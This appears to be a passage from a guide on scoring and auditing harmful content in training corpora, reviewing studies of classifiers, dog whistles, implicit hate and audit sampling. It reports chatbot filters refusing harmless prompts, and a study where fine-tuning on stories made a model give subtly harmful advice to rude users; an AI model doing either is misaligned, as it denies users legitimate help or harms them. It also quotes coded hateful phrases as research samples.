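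In *Kahaani*, Arif, Haroon and colleagues (2024) needed a model to check whether stories were suitable for children. They tested six models on 100 stories from Project Gutenberg, half of which their evaluators had judged unsuitable. GPT-4o had a "false positive rate" of 9%, and the other five had rates of 26% to 42%.

A "false positive" in this test is an unsuitable story that the model passed as suitable, which would be a miss in the terms used for harm scorers. The test doesn't report how often the models rejected suitable stories, and a model that rejected every story would have scored a perfect 0%. Some of the percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 50 stories, so the exact counts are uncertain.

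Two models can be equally accurate at recommending minimum ages for films and still tend to err in opposite directions. Nayeem and colleagues compared models' recommendations with those of Common Sense Media, an American guide for parents. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol were both wrong by just under a year on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol was too strict for 48% of films and too lenient for 21%, while Gemini was too strict for 15% and too lenient for 51%. A developer who filtered stories by recommended age would lose many more of them with GPT-5.6 Sol.

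Fan fiction is useful test material because its writers often add their own content warnings. In *Trigger Warnings*, Wolska, Schröder and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to predict from a work's text whether its writer had warned of violence, and reached F1 scores of 0.585 to 0.798. But these warnings cover the whole work and don't show which passage prompted them.

In *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?*, Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues (2024) looked for the specific passages that need a warning. They used keywords to find 4,135 five-sentence passages, and three annotators decided whether each needed a warning for a subject such as death, war or racism. At least one annotator wanted a warning for 1,901 passages, but all three agreed on a warning for only 353. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.35, about half what Mendu and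 colleagues reported for web pages.

Every model failed on some passages that mentioned a subject harmlessly or in the background. In one comic passage, medical students have to pay their tuition in corpses and have nearly emptied the local cemeteries. None of the annotators thought it needed a warning about death, but all the models gave it one. Prompted language models also flagged more passages than trained classifiers did. The models all date from 2024 or earlier. The labels record whether a passage might hurt a vulnerable reader, so a passage that condemns a killing can correctly get a warning.

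### A book's reputation

A scorer may have learned a lot about a famous book before reading it. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six models about 200 "restricted" books, which people had formally challenged in American schools or libraries, and 200 well-known books with no recorded challenge. The 17 prompts gave only each book's title and author, so the models' answers came from what they had already learned.

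| Books | Answers that mention sexual content | Estimated share of books that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 87.5% | About 65% |
| Unrestricted | 44.5% | About 5% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that models over-associate restricted books with sexual content. The models did mention it too often for those books, but the excess was larger for unrestricted books (about 40 percentage points, compared with 23). Some of the excess probably comes from the method, because one prompt asked for the most controversial or explicit scenes, and the keyword search that labelled the answers could count a statement that a book contains no sex as a mention of sexual content.

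For violence, the order was reversed. Models mentioned it in 86% of answers about unrestricted books and 76% of answers about restricted ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that models treat the violence in classics such as *War and Peace* and *Les Misérables* as historically instructive. Their explanation is plausible, but counting mentions doesn't measure approval, and the classics may contain more violence.

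The study is good evidence that models have expectations about books they haven't been shown, but weaker evidence that those expectations would change a harm score, because no model scored any of the books' text. A developer can test this by scoring the same chapters with the true title, no title and the title of a notorious book. If the scores differ, the scorer is partly judging the book's reputation, and it will probably give an unknown writer a higher harm score than Tolstoy for the same scene.

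### Role-play and requests for stories

Role-play often has no narrator. Two people, or a person and a chatbot, write in the first person as their characters, and the only sign that they don't mean what they write may be an agreement in the opening message. If a corpus stores each message as a separate document, the later messages look sincere.

Most of the evidence on role-play comes from filters on chatbots. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic used to group users' conversations by topic. Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged 60% of the conversations in a group about writing an "uncensored novel" with extreme sex and violence, and 31% of those in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

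Tamkin and colleagues present the unflagged conversations as possible misses. They treated a concern score from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the truth. Anthropic's rules also banned sexually explicit content regardless of a story's attitude to it, so the figures measure how well the classifiers enforced a policy and are weak evidence of how they handled stance. The classifiers also wrongly flagged some content, for example the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

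Filters still make such mistakes. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tests AI tools on designing interactive stories. It reports that Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless prompts as "violative cyber content", and refused again when the researchers retried. An OpenAI image model refused to produce a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital.

None of these rates applies to a corpus. A chatbot filter often has to judge a request before the story exists, while a corpus scorer has the finished text.

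### Whether vivid depictions of harm should stay

One argument for keeping dark fiction is that it teaches a model how people behave, including how they threaten, deceive and regret. *Lessons Without Borders?* cites a long tradition in literary theory which holds that stories teach by letting readers infer lessons from events, without stating rules. On that view, filtering out the cruelty in a story also removes what readers would learn from it. Arnett and colleagues also didn't want to filter out literary texts for describing violence, because such texts don't necessarily promote it.

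Users also often ask chatbots for stories. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) classed 34% of the chatbot conversations it studied as requests for fiction, though its definition covers anything imaginative or speculative. A model trained on text without villains would probably write villains poorly. These arguments are reasonable, but none of these works measured what a model loses when a developer removes dark fiction from its training data.

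The opposing argument is that a model may copy what characters do, whatever the story's moral. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of the stories, a helpful adviser responded to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the rude conversations.

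When helpful and dismissive characters had different verbal quirks, the assistant adopted the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. If this holds for ordinary fiction, a courteous doctor who poisons patients could influence an assistant more than a warlord who burns villages. A label for the work's stance would not capture that difference. The same concern applies to depictions of misaligned AI.

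Ordinary fiction may have a much weaker effect. The stories were only 500 to 1,000 words long and had no clear plot, and in the main experiments the model learned them as its own replies to requests for a story. A base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, gave similar results, so the reply format is a less important difference. But the experiments compared types of character, not the morals of the stories, so they can't show whether condemnation protects a model from copying what it reads. A direct test would train one model on stories in which the poisoner is disgraced and another on the same stories rewritten so that he prospers.

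## Catching endorsement that avoids harmful words

Readers often have to infer the stance of an essay or a forum post, as they do with a novel. The opinion column about the overrun pantry contains no insult or threat and never names the Velnians, so a word list scores it zero. Most research on this kind of writing is about veiled hatred of groups, which researchers call implicit hate. The results may not apply to veiled encouragement of self-harm or fraud.

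### Six ways to leave out the harmful words

The examples in the table below come from four papers. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) contains tweets from American hate groups, and *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) contains statements written by a language model. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) provides a glossary of dog whistles, expressions that sound innocent to most people but have a second, often hateful, meaning for insiders. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) tests detectors of implicit hate in Chinese and English.

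| Method | Example | What the reader has to know | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype and implication | A woman who rose quickly "must really know how to communicate with male bosses" | The stereotype that women trade sex for promotion | *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* |
| Coded term | "we need to end the cosmopolitan experiment" | Some antisemites say "cosmopolitan" when they mean "Jewish" | Mendelsohn and colleagues |
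| Euphemism | A "tailspin of culture, in our inner cities in particular" | "Inner city" can stand in for "Black" | Mendelsohn and colleagues |
| Irony | "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans" | The writer isn't horrified, and the group that posted it objects to non-white staff | ElSherief and colleagues |
| Pseudo-scientific tone | People "bred to be good at sports and entertainment, but not much else" | Nobody bred them, and the claim treats them as livestock | Hartvigsen and colleagues |
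| Leading question | "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist." | The slogan doesn't imply that white lives don't matter | ElSherief and colleagues |

A glossary can help a scorer understand "cosmopolitan" as a coded term, but it can't help them detect irony or a question that rests on a false premise.

### Datasets of implicit hate

ElSherief and colleagues wanted to collect the hate that word lists miss. They gathered 4.7 million tweets from 2015 to 2017 from the three most-followed Twitter accounts for each of eight kinds of American hate group. They kept tweets on each group's favourite subjects, then removed any that a classifier or a list of slurs and swear words flagged. Crowdworkers labelled about 19,100 of the remaining tweets and found 4,909 implicitly hateful ones and 933 explicitly hateful ones. The crowdworkers could not reliably sort the implicit ones into types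 such as irony and stereotype, so the team trained three research assistants to do it.

Perspective found 61% of the implicit hate, but only half of the tweets it flagged were hateful. A BERT encoder trained on the new labels found 73%, and 68% of the tweets it flagged were hateful. The team read 100 of the hateful tweets the encoder missed. Coded symbols such as "WPWW" (white pride world wide) appeared in 15 of them, so even a perfect glossary would have fixed few of the errors. In 19, the hate depended on how parts of the text related to each other, as in "I like him and he's white", where "and" suggests "because". Others relied on irony, idiom or the way the writer framed a group.

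Hartvigsen and colleagues tried to correct a different fault in classifiers, which had learned to treat the name of a minority group as a sign of hate because such names often appeared in hateful text in their training data. The team had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half meant to be toxic and half meant to be harmless, so that a group's name would not indicate whether a statement was toxic. Only 1.8% of the statements contain a slur or swear word.

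*ToxiGen* measures classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On the part of the dataset that people had checked, HateBERT scored 0.57 before training on *ToxiGen* and 0.96 afterwards.

That jump overstates what HateBERT learned. On three collections written mostly by people, its AUC rose from 0.47–0.60 to 0.66–0.71. Its starting score on *ToxiGen* was low partly because the team had generated some of the statements to fool it. Many of the training labels were probably also wrong, because GPT-3 didn't always write what the prompt called for. In a check of 62 toxic prompts, human raters judged only about two-thirds of the resulting statements toxic, and only 40% of those written to fool HateBERT.

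The retrained classifier, ToxiGen HateBERT, did badly on hate from other sources. In Gligorić and colleagues' test of replies to hate, it missed 78% of the hateful statements, and Perspective's toxicity score missed 37%. Both also flagged many of the replies, so their false alarms on counter-speech did not come with good coverage of hate. Switching to Perspective's separate "insult" score would not help, since it flagged only 4% of the replies but missed 61% of the hateful statements. A claim that a whole people is "born greedy" can be made calmly, without the rudeness of many insults.

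### Why a list of coded terms repeats the first error

Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles and tested how Perspective handled them. They filled each of 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck with a group's ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle. Perspective rated the versions with dog whistles as much less toxic than the others, although the rest of the sentence was the same.

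Adding the 340 terms to a block list would also flag innocent uses, because most of the terms have innocent meanings too. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that these meanings may be more common than the coded ones. Antisemites use "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve" as codes, for example, and a list containing those terms would flag the financial press. Other terms, such as "goy", a Yiddish word for someone who isn't Jewish, originated with the targeted group.

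Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, tried to separate the coded uses from the innocent ones. They searched 45 controversial Reddit forums and more than a century of US Congress speeches for the glossary's terms and found about seven million matches. For a sample of just over 100,000 matches, they gave GPT-4 a term, its coded meaning and a set of passages containing the term. They kept a passage only if the model labeled it coded in all three runs.

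That left 16,550 passages, or about one in six. The true share in the sample is probably higher, because the method discards doubtful cases to avoid false flags. The share is probably lower on ordinary web pages than in controversial forums. A block list would have flagged every match.

People who criticise coded language also have to refer to it. Kruk and colleagues checked 400 of the passages that GPT-4 had called coded and counted 10.6% as mistakes, even after accepting coded meanings missing from the glossary. Most of these passages referred to the coded meaning without endorsing it. In one, a member of Congress warned in 2001 that the United States might turn its campaign against terrorism "into a war against Islam". A journalist explaining a dog whistle can be mistaken for someone endorsing it, as can the grandchild who quotes "Velnians are vermin" to call it a lie.

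Lists also go out of date. In 1988, a group supporting George Bush's presidential campaign ran an advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black man imprisoned for murder who had committed rape while on leave from prison. Very conservative members of Congress used Horton's name that year. After critics called the advertisement racist, the members who mentioned him were more liberal on average. A list that included his name could then flag mostly critics. An old code can also acquire a new target. Kruk and colleagues found Reddit users calling liberals "terrorists", which the glossary lists as a code for Muslims.

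A block list might even make later models worse at spotting coded language, because it would remove articles that expose covert meanings. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have learned some of these meanings from such articles.

A glossary is more useful as a reference for the scorer. When a listed term appears, the program can add its coded meaning to the prompt and ask whether the passage uses that meaning. The prompt should also ask whether the writer endorses it, since Kruk and colleagues' method often confused using a coded meaning with endorsing it. Someone still has to keep the glossary current. *IYKYK* (2025) describes research that identifies candidate terms by who uses them and when, and that has experts judge words from examples of their use.

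### What language models recognise

GPT-3 gave the covert meaning of dog whistles in 8.5% of its answers when the prompt included no explanation. This rose to 54.3% when Mendelsohn and colleagues defined "dog whistle" in the prompt and said that each term "secretly" meant something. GPT-3 did better on dog whistles from formal politics than on those from the internet.

Kruk and colleagues then compared newer models with crowdworkers on 100 passages, half of which contained a dog whistle. GPT-4 correctly decided whether one was present 85% of the time, compared with 67% for the crowdworkers. The best model, an early version of Gemini, chose the right meaning 73.5% of the time when given examples, compared with 47% for the crowdworkers. An ordinary annotator checking a scorer may therefore record a correct flag as a mistake if they don't know the code.

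In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets, 17% of which human annotators had labelled antisemitic. Even the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached an F1 of only 0.66. That score required a majority vote over 30 runs for each tweet, and few developers would have enough compute to do this for a whole corpus.

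The best prompt had five steps. Removing them one at a time showed that three helped all the models tested: looking for sarcasm and criticism, asking whether the writer was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it, and judging the writer's overall stance towards Jewish people. Telling the models to compare the tweet with an official definition of antisemitism seemed to make most of them slightly worse.

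Patel and colleagues also read 260 tweets that all eight models got wrong. Most of the false positives involved stereotypes or offensive language, and most of the false negatives were quotations or news reports. The models flagged a sarcastic tweet that mocked antisemites by pretending to be shocked that the financier George Soros might not control all Jews. They also flagged a fan's tweet about the baseball player Kiké Hernández, whose nickname resembles a slur. A scorer trained to detect hidden hate can evidently flag harmless text too.

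Definitions did help in a related test. Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, gave models reports of real incidents. GPT-4o failed to recognise one as antisemitic until the prompt defined particular kinds of harm, and definitions helped most with rhetoric such as old antisemitic tropes. These definitions were more specific than the one Patel and colleagues used, which may explain the difference. The test also measures whether a model recognises the incident a report describes, not whether the report endorses it. Halevy and colleagues note that Perspective is being retired, so a new scorer will need another tool.

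Newer models detect some machine-written hate well. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's labels with human labels on text that language models had produced, much of it in response to prompts for hateful statements. GPT-5-mini had a recall of 92% and a precision of 82%. The test didn't measure veiled endorsement separately, so these results are weak evidence of how well the model detects it. Becker and colleagues cite another benchmark, SoftHateBench, on which many systems that detect explicit hate fail when the same hostility is expressed as an argument that stays within a platform's rules. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) also cites a finding that GPT-4o often misreads hateful metaphors.

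Choosing a model usually means trading misses against false flags. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on coded language in Chinese customer reviews, with a definition and examples in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but lost precision, and no model was best on every measure. Few of these reviews would trigger a model's caution about hate, so that caution is probably not the only cause of the trade-off. These studies didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better on all these tasks.

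### Arguments made of harmless sentences

Some endorsement isn't in any single sentence. Here is an invented letter to a newspaper:

"The granary holds enough to feed this town until April. Forty Velnian families have settled by the river since August. With them here, the grain will last until February. A parent's first duty is to their own children. The council meets on Thursday, and the south road is still open."

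The letter consists of facts, a calculation and a principle that most parents would accept. Together, its sentences lead the reader to conclude that forty families should be driven out in winter, though none of them states this. Scoring each sentence separately therefore gives no reason to flag the letter, and no rule for aggregating the scores can recover the missing conclusion, as with the polite pamphlet.

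If the last sentence were "The council meets on Thursday, and the coast still has grain to sell," the letter would argue for buying food. A developer can use pairs like this to test whether a scorer follows an argument, because four of the five sentences are identical and neither ending is hateful by itself.

It can help to have a model write down the conclusion a text leads to, then judge the text's stance on that conclusion. ElSherief and colleagues collected such written implications from annotators. For a tweet predicting that white people would soon no longer be a majority anywhere, an annotator wrote that "minorities want to take over the world". GPT-2, trained on these annotations, learned to produce similar statements. A written conclusion also lets a person check whether the scorer has read too much into the text.

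A suspicious reader can find a cruel conclusion in almost any article about housing or food supplies. A sensible test of a harmful reading is whether it explains something in the text that the innocent reading doesn't. In the letter, the open road has no obvious purpose unless somebody is going to leave by it. If both readings explain everything in the text, its stance is "unclear".

People will still disagree about political writing. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, one sentence accused the Democratic Party of using "the guise of asylum" to bring in foreigners and win votes. All three guardrail models flagged it and none of the four pretraining filters did. An annotator wanted to keep it as a political viewpoint. Another 2,948 sentences passed every filter, although one guardrail model put them in its category for toxicity and harmful portrayals of groups. Some of these are probably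 harmful sentences that the filters missed, but people may disagree about others, as they did about the asylum sentence.

Sometimes the missing context is outside the document. The annotators who labelled the tweets in Patel and colleagues' study could open links and see images and replies, but the models were given only the text. For some of the antisemitic tweets that the models missed, the researchers agreed that the text alone didn't justify the label.

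### What the source can add

Insiders understand a dog whistle partly because they recognise who is speaking. "Cosmopolitan" in a travel magazine is almost certainly innocent, while on a white nationalist site it may well not be. If a crawl stored the web address, a scorer can use it as evidence, combining it with the text as follows:

Final odds of endorsement = odds from the text × R

R is the probability that an endorsing text comes from this site, divided by the probability that a harmless text does. Suppose R is 30. If the text alone gives a sentence about "the cosmopolitan experiment" a 10% chance of being coded endorsement, its odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying by R raises the odds to 30 to 9, or a 77% chance. A bread recipe on the same site with a 0.1% chance rises only to about 3%. Source information can therefore settle a doubtful case without marking everything the site publishes as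 harmful. This calculation assumes that the text and the site are separate evidence. If the estimate from the text already reflects the site's recognizable style, multiplying by R counts the same evidence twice.

Flagging everything from a suspect source is guilt by association, and it is inaccurate even for hate groups. Of the roughly 19,100 tweets that ElSherief and colleagues had labelled, 13,291 were not hateful, so flagging them all would have given a precision of about 30%. The team had already removed the most explicit tweets, so precision on everything the accounts posted might have been higher. The team also relied on a list of hate groups from the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights organisation, to choose the accounts. A developer who uses such a list adopts its compilers' judgement about who belongs on it.

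The source of a text doesn't reliably show whether it is harmful either. About a fifth of the coded passages that Kruk and colleagues collected came from speeches in Congress. A university archive may also hold an extremist pamphlet, and an extremist site may copy an ordinary news report.

An author's other writing can be better evidence than the site, especially for irony. The complaint about Disney could be a harmless joke from someone who usually mocks nationalists. But crawled comments may have lost their authors' names, and two people can share a name. The developer should store the source separately from the stance and record when the source changed a decision. To measure the source's influence, the developer can score harmless pages, such as bread recipes, once with their real addresses and once with the address of a notorious site. If the scorer flags pages only when they carry the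 notorious address, it is giving the address too much weight.

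## Auditing the scorer before and after it runs

A full audit checks for many biases besides the one tested by scoring the same bread recipe under two web addresses. Before the scorer runs on the corpus, the developer measures its errors on documents with known correct labels. Afterwards, people read samples of the pages it flagged and the pages it passed.

### A test set that crosses kind of writing with stance

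The test set should include each important kind of writing, such as news, health advice, history, fiction, opinion and forum posts, in every stance it can take. If all the endorsement came from forums and all the neutral text from newspapers, a scorer could do well just by recognising newspapers, so the set also needs news reports that endorse an attack and forum posts that condemn one.

Each combination of a kind of writing and a stance is a cell, and the developer should report the share of documents that the scorer flags in each cell. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues reported HateCheck's results in a similar way, with separate figures for each skill. They also wrote each harmless case as a small variation on a hateful one. These results from 2020 are for Perspective and SiftNinja, another commercial filter:

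| Test cases | Correct label | Flagged by Perspective | Flagged by SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit expressions of hatred | Hateful | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Denials that a group's lives matter, and similar | Hateful | 96.4% | 2.9% |
| Denials that a group deserves to die, and similar | Harmless | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| Denunciations that quote hate | Harmless | 84.4% | 20.2% |

SiftNinja wrongly flagged far fewer of the harmless cases than Perspective did, but only because it flagged so little overall. A developer who tested only for false flags would have chosen SiftNinja, which missed 92% of explicit hatred.

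Each cell needs enough documents to give a usable estimate. With 100 documents in a cell and a flag rate of 20%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. Mendu and colleagues report 83% recall on the self-harm pages in TTP-Eval, but there are only 12 such pages, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 52% to 98%.

A test set with 100 documents for each combination of six kinds of writing and three stances has 1,800 documents. Some combinations will be hard to find on the web. A language model can write the missing documents, but machine-written tests may be too easy. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) reports that moderation models averaged an F1 of 0.92 on a machine-written version of HateCheck. On TweetEval, a set of human-labelled tweets, OpenAI's moderation model reached at most 0.73 for offensive language. The two sets also define their labels differently, which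 may explain part of the gap.

The choice of annotators matters too. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compares the judgements of eight language models and moderation systems, along with Perspective, with those of community members on posts containing three slurs. None of the systems reliably agreed with the community, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. If outsiders had labelled the posts, they might have made the same mistakes as the systems, and the test would have missed those mistakes.

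### From flag rates to precision

The flag rates from the test set don't give the precision on the corpus, because the corpus contains far more harmless pages. Suppose that 3% of a million pages endorse harm, 8% discuss it and 89% have nothing to do with it. These shares are within the ranges that Mendu and colleagues estimated for web corpora. A scorer flags 80% of the endorsing pages, 20% of the discussing pages and 0.5% of the unrelated ones:

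| Pages | Number | Flag rate | Flagged pages | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse harm | 30,000 | 80% | 24,000 | 54% |
| Discuss harm | 80,000 | 20% | 16,000 | 36% |
| Unrelated | 890,000 | 0.5% | 4,450 | 10% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 4.4% | 44,450 | 100% |

Precision is 54%, and most of the false flags are on pages that discuss harm. If the developer cuts the flag rate on those pages from 20% to 5%, the scorer flags 32,450 pages and precision rises to 74%. Either halving the flag rate on unrelated pages or raising recall from 80% to 90% would instead raise precision only from 54% to 57%.

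Accuracy, the share of all pages that the scorer labels correctly, is 97.4% in this example, but a program that flagged nothing would get 97%. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, show the same problem with real comments. They built a ten-keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million comments, 5.9% of which were toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but it found only 33% of the toxic comments.

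The 20% flag rate on discussion is an average. It could come from 50,000 news pages flagged at 10%, 20,000 history pages at 25% and 10,000 health pages at 60%. The developer would then lose most of the corpus's health writing on the subject, so the results for each cell matter even when the average looks acceptable.

Flagging a high proportion of discussion isn't a fault when the aim is to remove a whole subject. Tice and colleagues had that aim, though they think their rule-based filter is probably unsuitable for production training runs.

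A scorer's error rates can also vary greatly between collections of text. Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective's false positive rate was 1.2% on ToxiGen's machine-written statements and 42.3% on HateXplain, a set of short posts written by people. The developer therefore has to check the scorer's decisions on the training corpus itself.

### Reading a sample of the flagged pages

The developer should draw the sample at random from all the flagged pages. Taking the first few hundred from one file is risky, because neighbouring pages may come from the same site. A random sample of 400 flags in the example would contain about 216 endorsing pages, 144 discussing pages and 40 unrelated ones. It would estimate the precision of 54% to within about five points:

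1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 400) ≈ 0.049

The margin of error depends on the sample size and barely changes with the size of the corpus. Reading 1,600 flags would halve it.

A sample of 400 is enough to detect an improvement from 54% to 74%. Reliably distinguishing 54% from 57% would take more than 4,000 flags from each version of the scorer. Reading only the pages that one version flags and the other passes is a quicker way to compare two versions, because the rest can't explain the difference.

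The annotators shouldn't know which pages the scorer flagged. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, make this point about software that searches company files for evidence in lawsuits. They warn that if reviewers know or can guess how a document was previously classified, there is no limit to how far off the estimates could be. The simplest protection is to mix flagged and unflagged pages in one batch and hide the scores.

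Annotators disagree even when they work blind. Grossman and Cormack estimate that if one expert classified a whole collection of legal files and was graded against a second expert's judgements, the first would get about 65% precision and 65% recall. A developer should measure how well the annotators agree with each other before treating every disagreement with them as the scorer's error.

### Finding the pages the scorer missed

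In the example, the scorer misses 6,000 endorsing pages among the 955,550 it leaves unflagged. A random sample of 300 unflagged pages would contain about two misses, with a 15% chance of containing none. If annotators found exactly two, the true number of missed pages could be anywhere from about 800 to 23,000. With 24,000 endorsing pages correctly flagged, recall could then be anywhere from 51% to 97%. A sample of this size is therefore enough to detect very poor recall, but too small to distinguish good recall from mediocre recall.

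Lawyers call the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points in the worst case, when half of the documents are relevant. In the example, elusion is only 0.63%, so 2,399 pages would give a margin of about 0.3 points, and the estimate could still be off by about half of the true value. By Wei and colleagues' formula, estimating elusion to within a fifth of its true value would take about 15,200 pages.

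Stratified sampling reduces this work. The developer sorts the unflagged pages into groups by how likely they are to be misses, samples each group separately, and weights the results by the size of each group. Suppose that a second classifier picks out 50,000 suspicious pages containing 4,000 of the misses, and the other 905,550 pages contain the remaining 2,000. Annotators read 500 pages from the suspicious group and 1,500 from the rest:

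Estimated misses = 50,000 × (misses found / 500) + 905,550 × (misses found / 1,500)

They would typically find 40 misses in the first group and three or four in the second. The margin of error would be about 2,500 pages, compared with 3,300 for a plain random sample of 2,000. In tests on real Reddit comments, Wei and colleagues estimated that stratifying would reduce the labels needed by 15 to 42%.

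A poor second classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people make the final judgement and every page has a known chance of selection. Using the original scorer to form the groups could lose much of the benefit, because it scores politely worded endorsement near zero. These misses would fall in the large, lightly sampled group, where each one found represents about 600 pages.

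*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method used at the image-sharing site Pinterest. The method is more likely to sample items with more views and higher risk scores, and it then corrects the estimate for these unequal chances of selection. Using risk scores increased the share of violating items in the samples by 6 to 11 times. In a simulation, relying on the scores too heavily made the estimate worse, because a few violations among low-risk items then dominated it.

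### When a language model labels the audit

Pinterest's system uses a language model to label its samples, which Dobi and colleagues report costs less than a tenth as much as human review. This would make a sample of 15,200 pages affordable, but even a small false positive rate can ruin an estimate of something rare. Suppose a model reads 10,000 unflagged pages, 63 of which are misses. If it recognises 90% of the misses and wrongly marks 1% of the other pages, it will report about 156 misses, and about 99 of them will be false.

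People can then read the 156 pages and discard the false ones. If there are too many pages to read, a correction can estimate the true share from the share the model reports:

True share = (reported share − f) / (r − f)

Here f is the model's false positive rate and r is its recall. The developer estimates both by having people label some of the same sample. The correction is sensitive to errors in f. In this example, it gives the right answer of 0.63% if the developer estimates f at 1%, but only 0.4% if the estimate is 1.2%.

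The audit also has to cover every stage of filtering. If a word list determines which pages reach a classifier, the sample of unflagged pages must include pages that the word list screened out.

### The June 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

In an audit published in June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues compared pretraining filters with guardrail models and human judgement. They took 102,727 English pages from Common Crawl and identified sentences that mention people's gender or origin. The four filters were *Dolma*'s fastText classifier, HateBERT and two word lists that also appear in the earlier seven-filter benchmark. The guardrails were Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and the research model MD-Judge. At least one filter flagged 72,659 of the sentences.

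The guardrails agreed more with the sexual word list used for C4 than with any other filter. Cohen's kappa with the list was 0.50 for both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, and 0.25 for Llama Guard. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed less with Llama Guard (0.34 and 0.30) than with the list. This suggests that they rely partly on sexual vocabulary but doesn't prove it, because a word list and a good guardrail should both flag pornography.

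Most of the systems also flagged transgender people and women more often. These are the shares of sentences that each system flagged, by the people mentioned:

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hate word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| *Dolma* classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
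| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These rates are far higher than they would be on ordinary web text, because the comparison used only sentences that at least one filter had flagged. As in the seven-filter benchmark, the gaps may partly reflect real differences in subject matter, and the audit doesn't report human verdicts for each group.

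Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences. For each one, they said whether they would remove it and what harm could follow from keeping it and from removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text the guardrails flagged.

Stranisci and colleagues sorted the reasons for keeping or removing sentences into categories. After practical information, the most common reasons for keeping a sentence were a political viewpoint (54 sentences) and the representation of a group (37). The most common reasons for removing one were sexualised commodification (41), soft invitations to risky behaviour (35) and racialised objectification (32).

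It is a good idea to ask about the harm of removing a text as well as the harm of keeping it, because an annotator asked only whether the text is harmful has no reason to consider what a model would lose without it. But the first question has annotators decide what to do with the text rather than label its stance. Someone might recognise that a text endorses hatred and still keep it as a political viewpoint. Auditors of a stance scorer should therefore ask annotators for the text's stance before asking what to do with it.

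The retention figures have other limits. The team deliberately overrepresented disagreements between the systems in the 500 sentences and didn't weight the results back to the full collection. The annotators also had to judge whether to remove a document while seeing only isolated sentences.

The two annotators gave the same answer 85% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.46. If each of them kept five sentences out of six, they would agree on 72% by chance:

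(5/6)² + (1/6)² ≈ 0.72

Their agreement therefore covered a little under half of the distance between chance and perfection.

Other people would remove some of the text that the annotators kept. The annotators kept a sentence advertising "call girls in Hyderabad" on the grounds that sex workers might feel unrepresented without it, but marked an advertisement for webcam performers for removal because it objectified sex workers. The three guardrails flagged both. A developer who excludes commercial sexual content would consider the flag on the Hyderabad advertisement correct. The audit is good evidence that these systems often disagree with people, but the size of the disagreement depends heavily on which sentences and annotators are used.

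### Warning signs in the flags

A developer can find some faults without reading every flagged page, by looking for patterns in the flags.

| Pattern | Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A few sites supply many of the flags | The scorer reacts to a menu, a slogan or the site's address | Remove the repeated text or address and score the pages again |
| One topic has a much higher flag rate than similar ones | The scorer reacts to the topic's vocabulary | Have people label flagged and unflagged pages on that topic |
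| Longer pages get more flags | Small errors add up under the maximum rule | Join harmless passages into longer documents and score them |
| Mentions of one group get more flags | The scorer associates the group with harm | Swap the group's name in neutral sentences |
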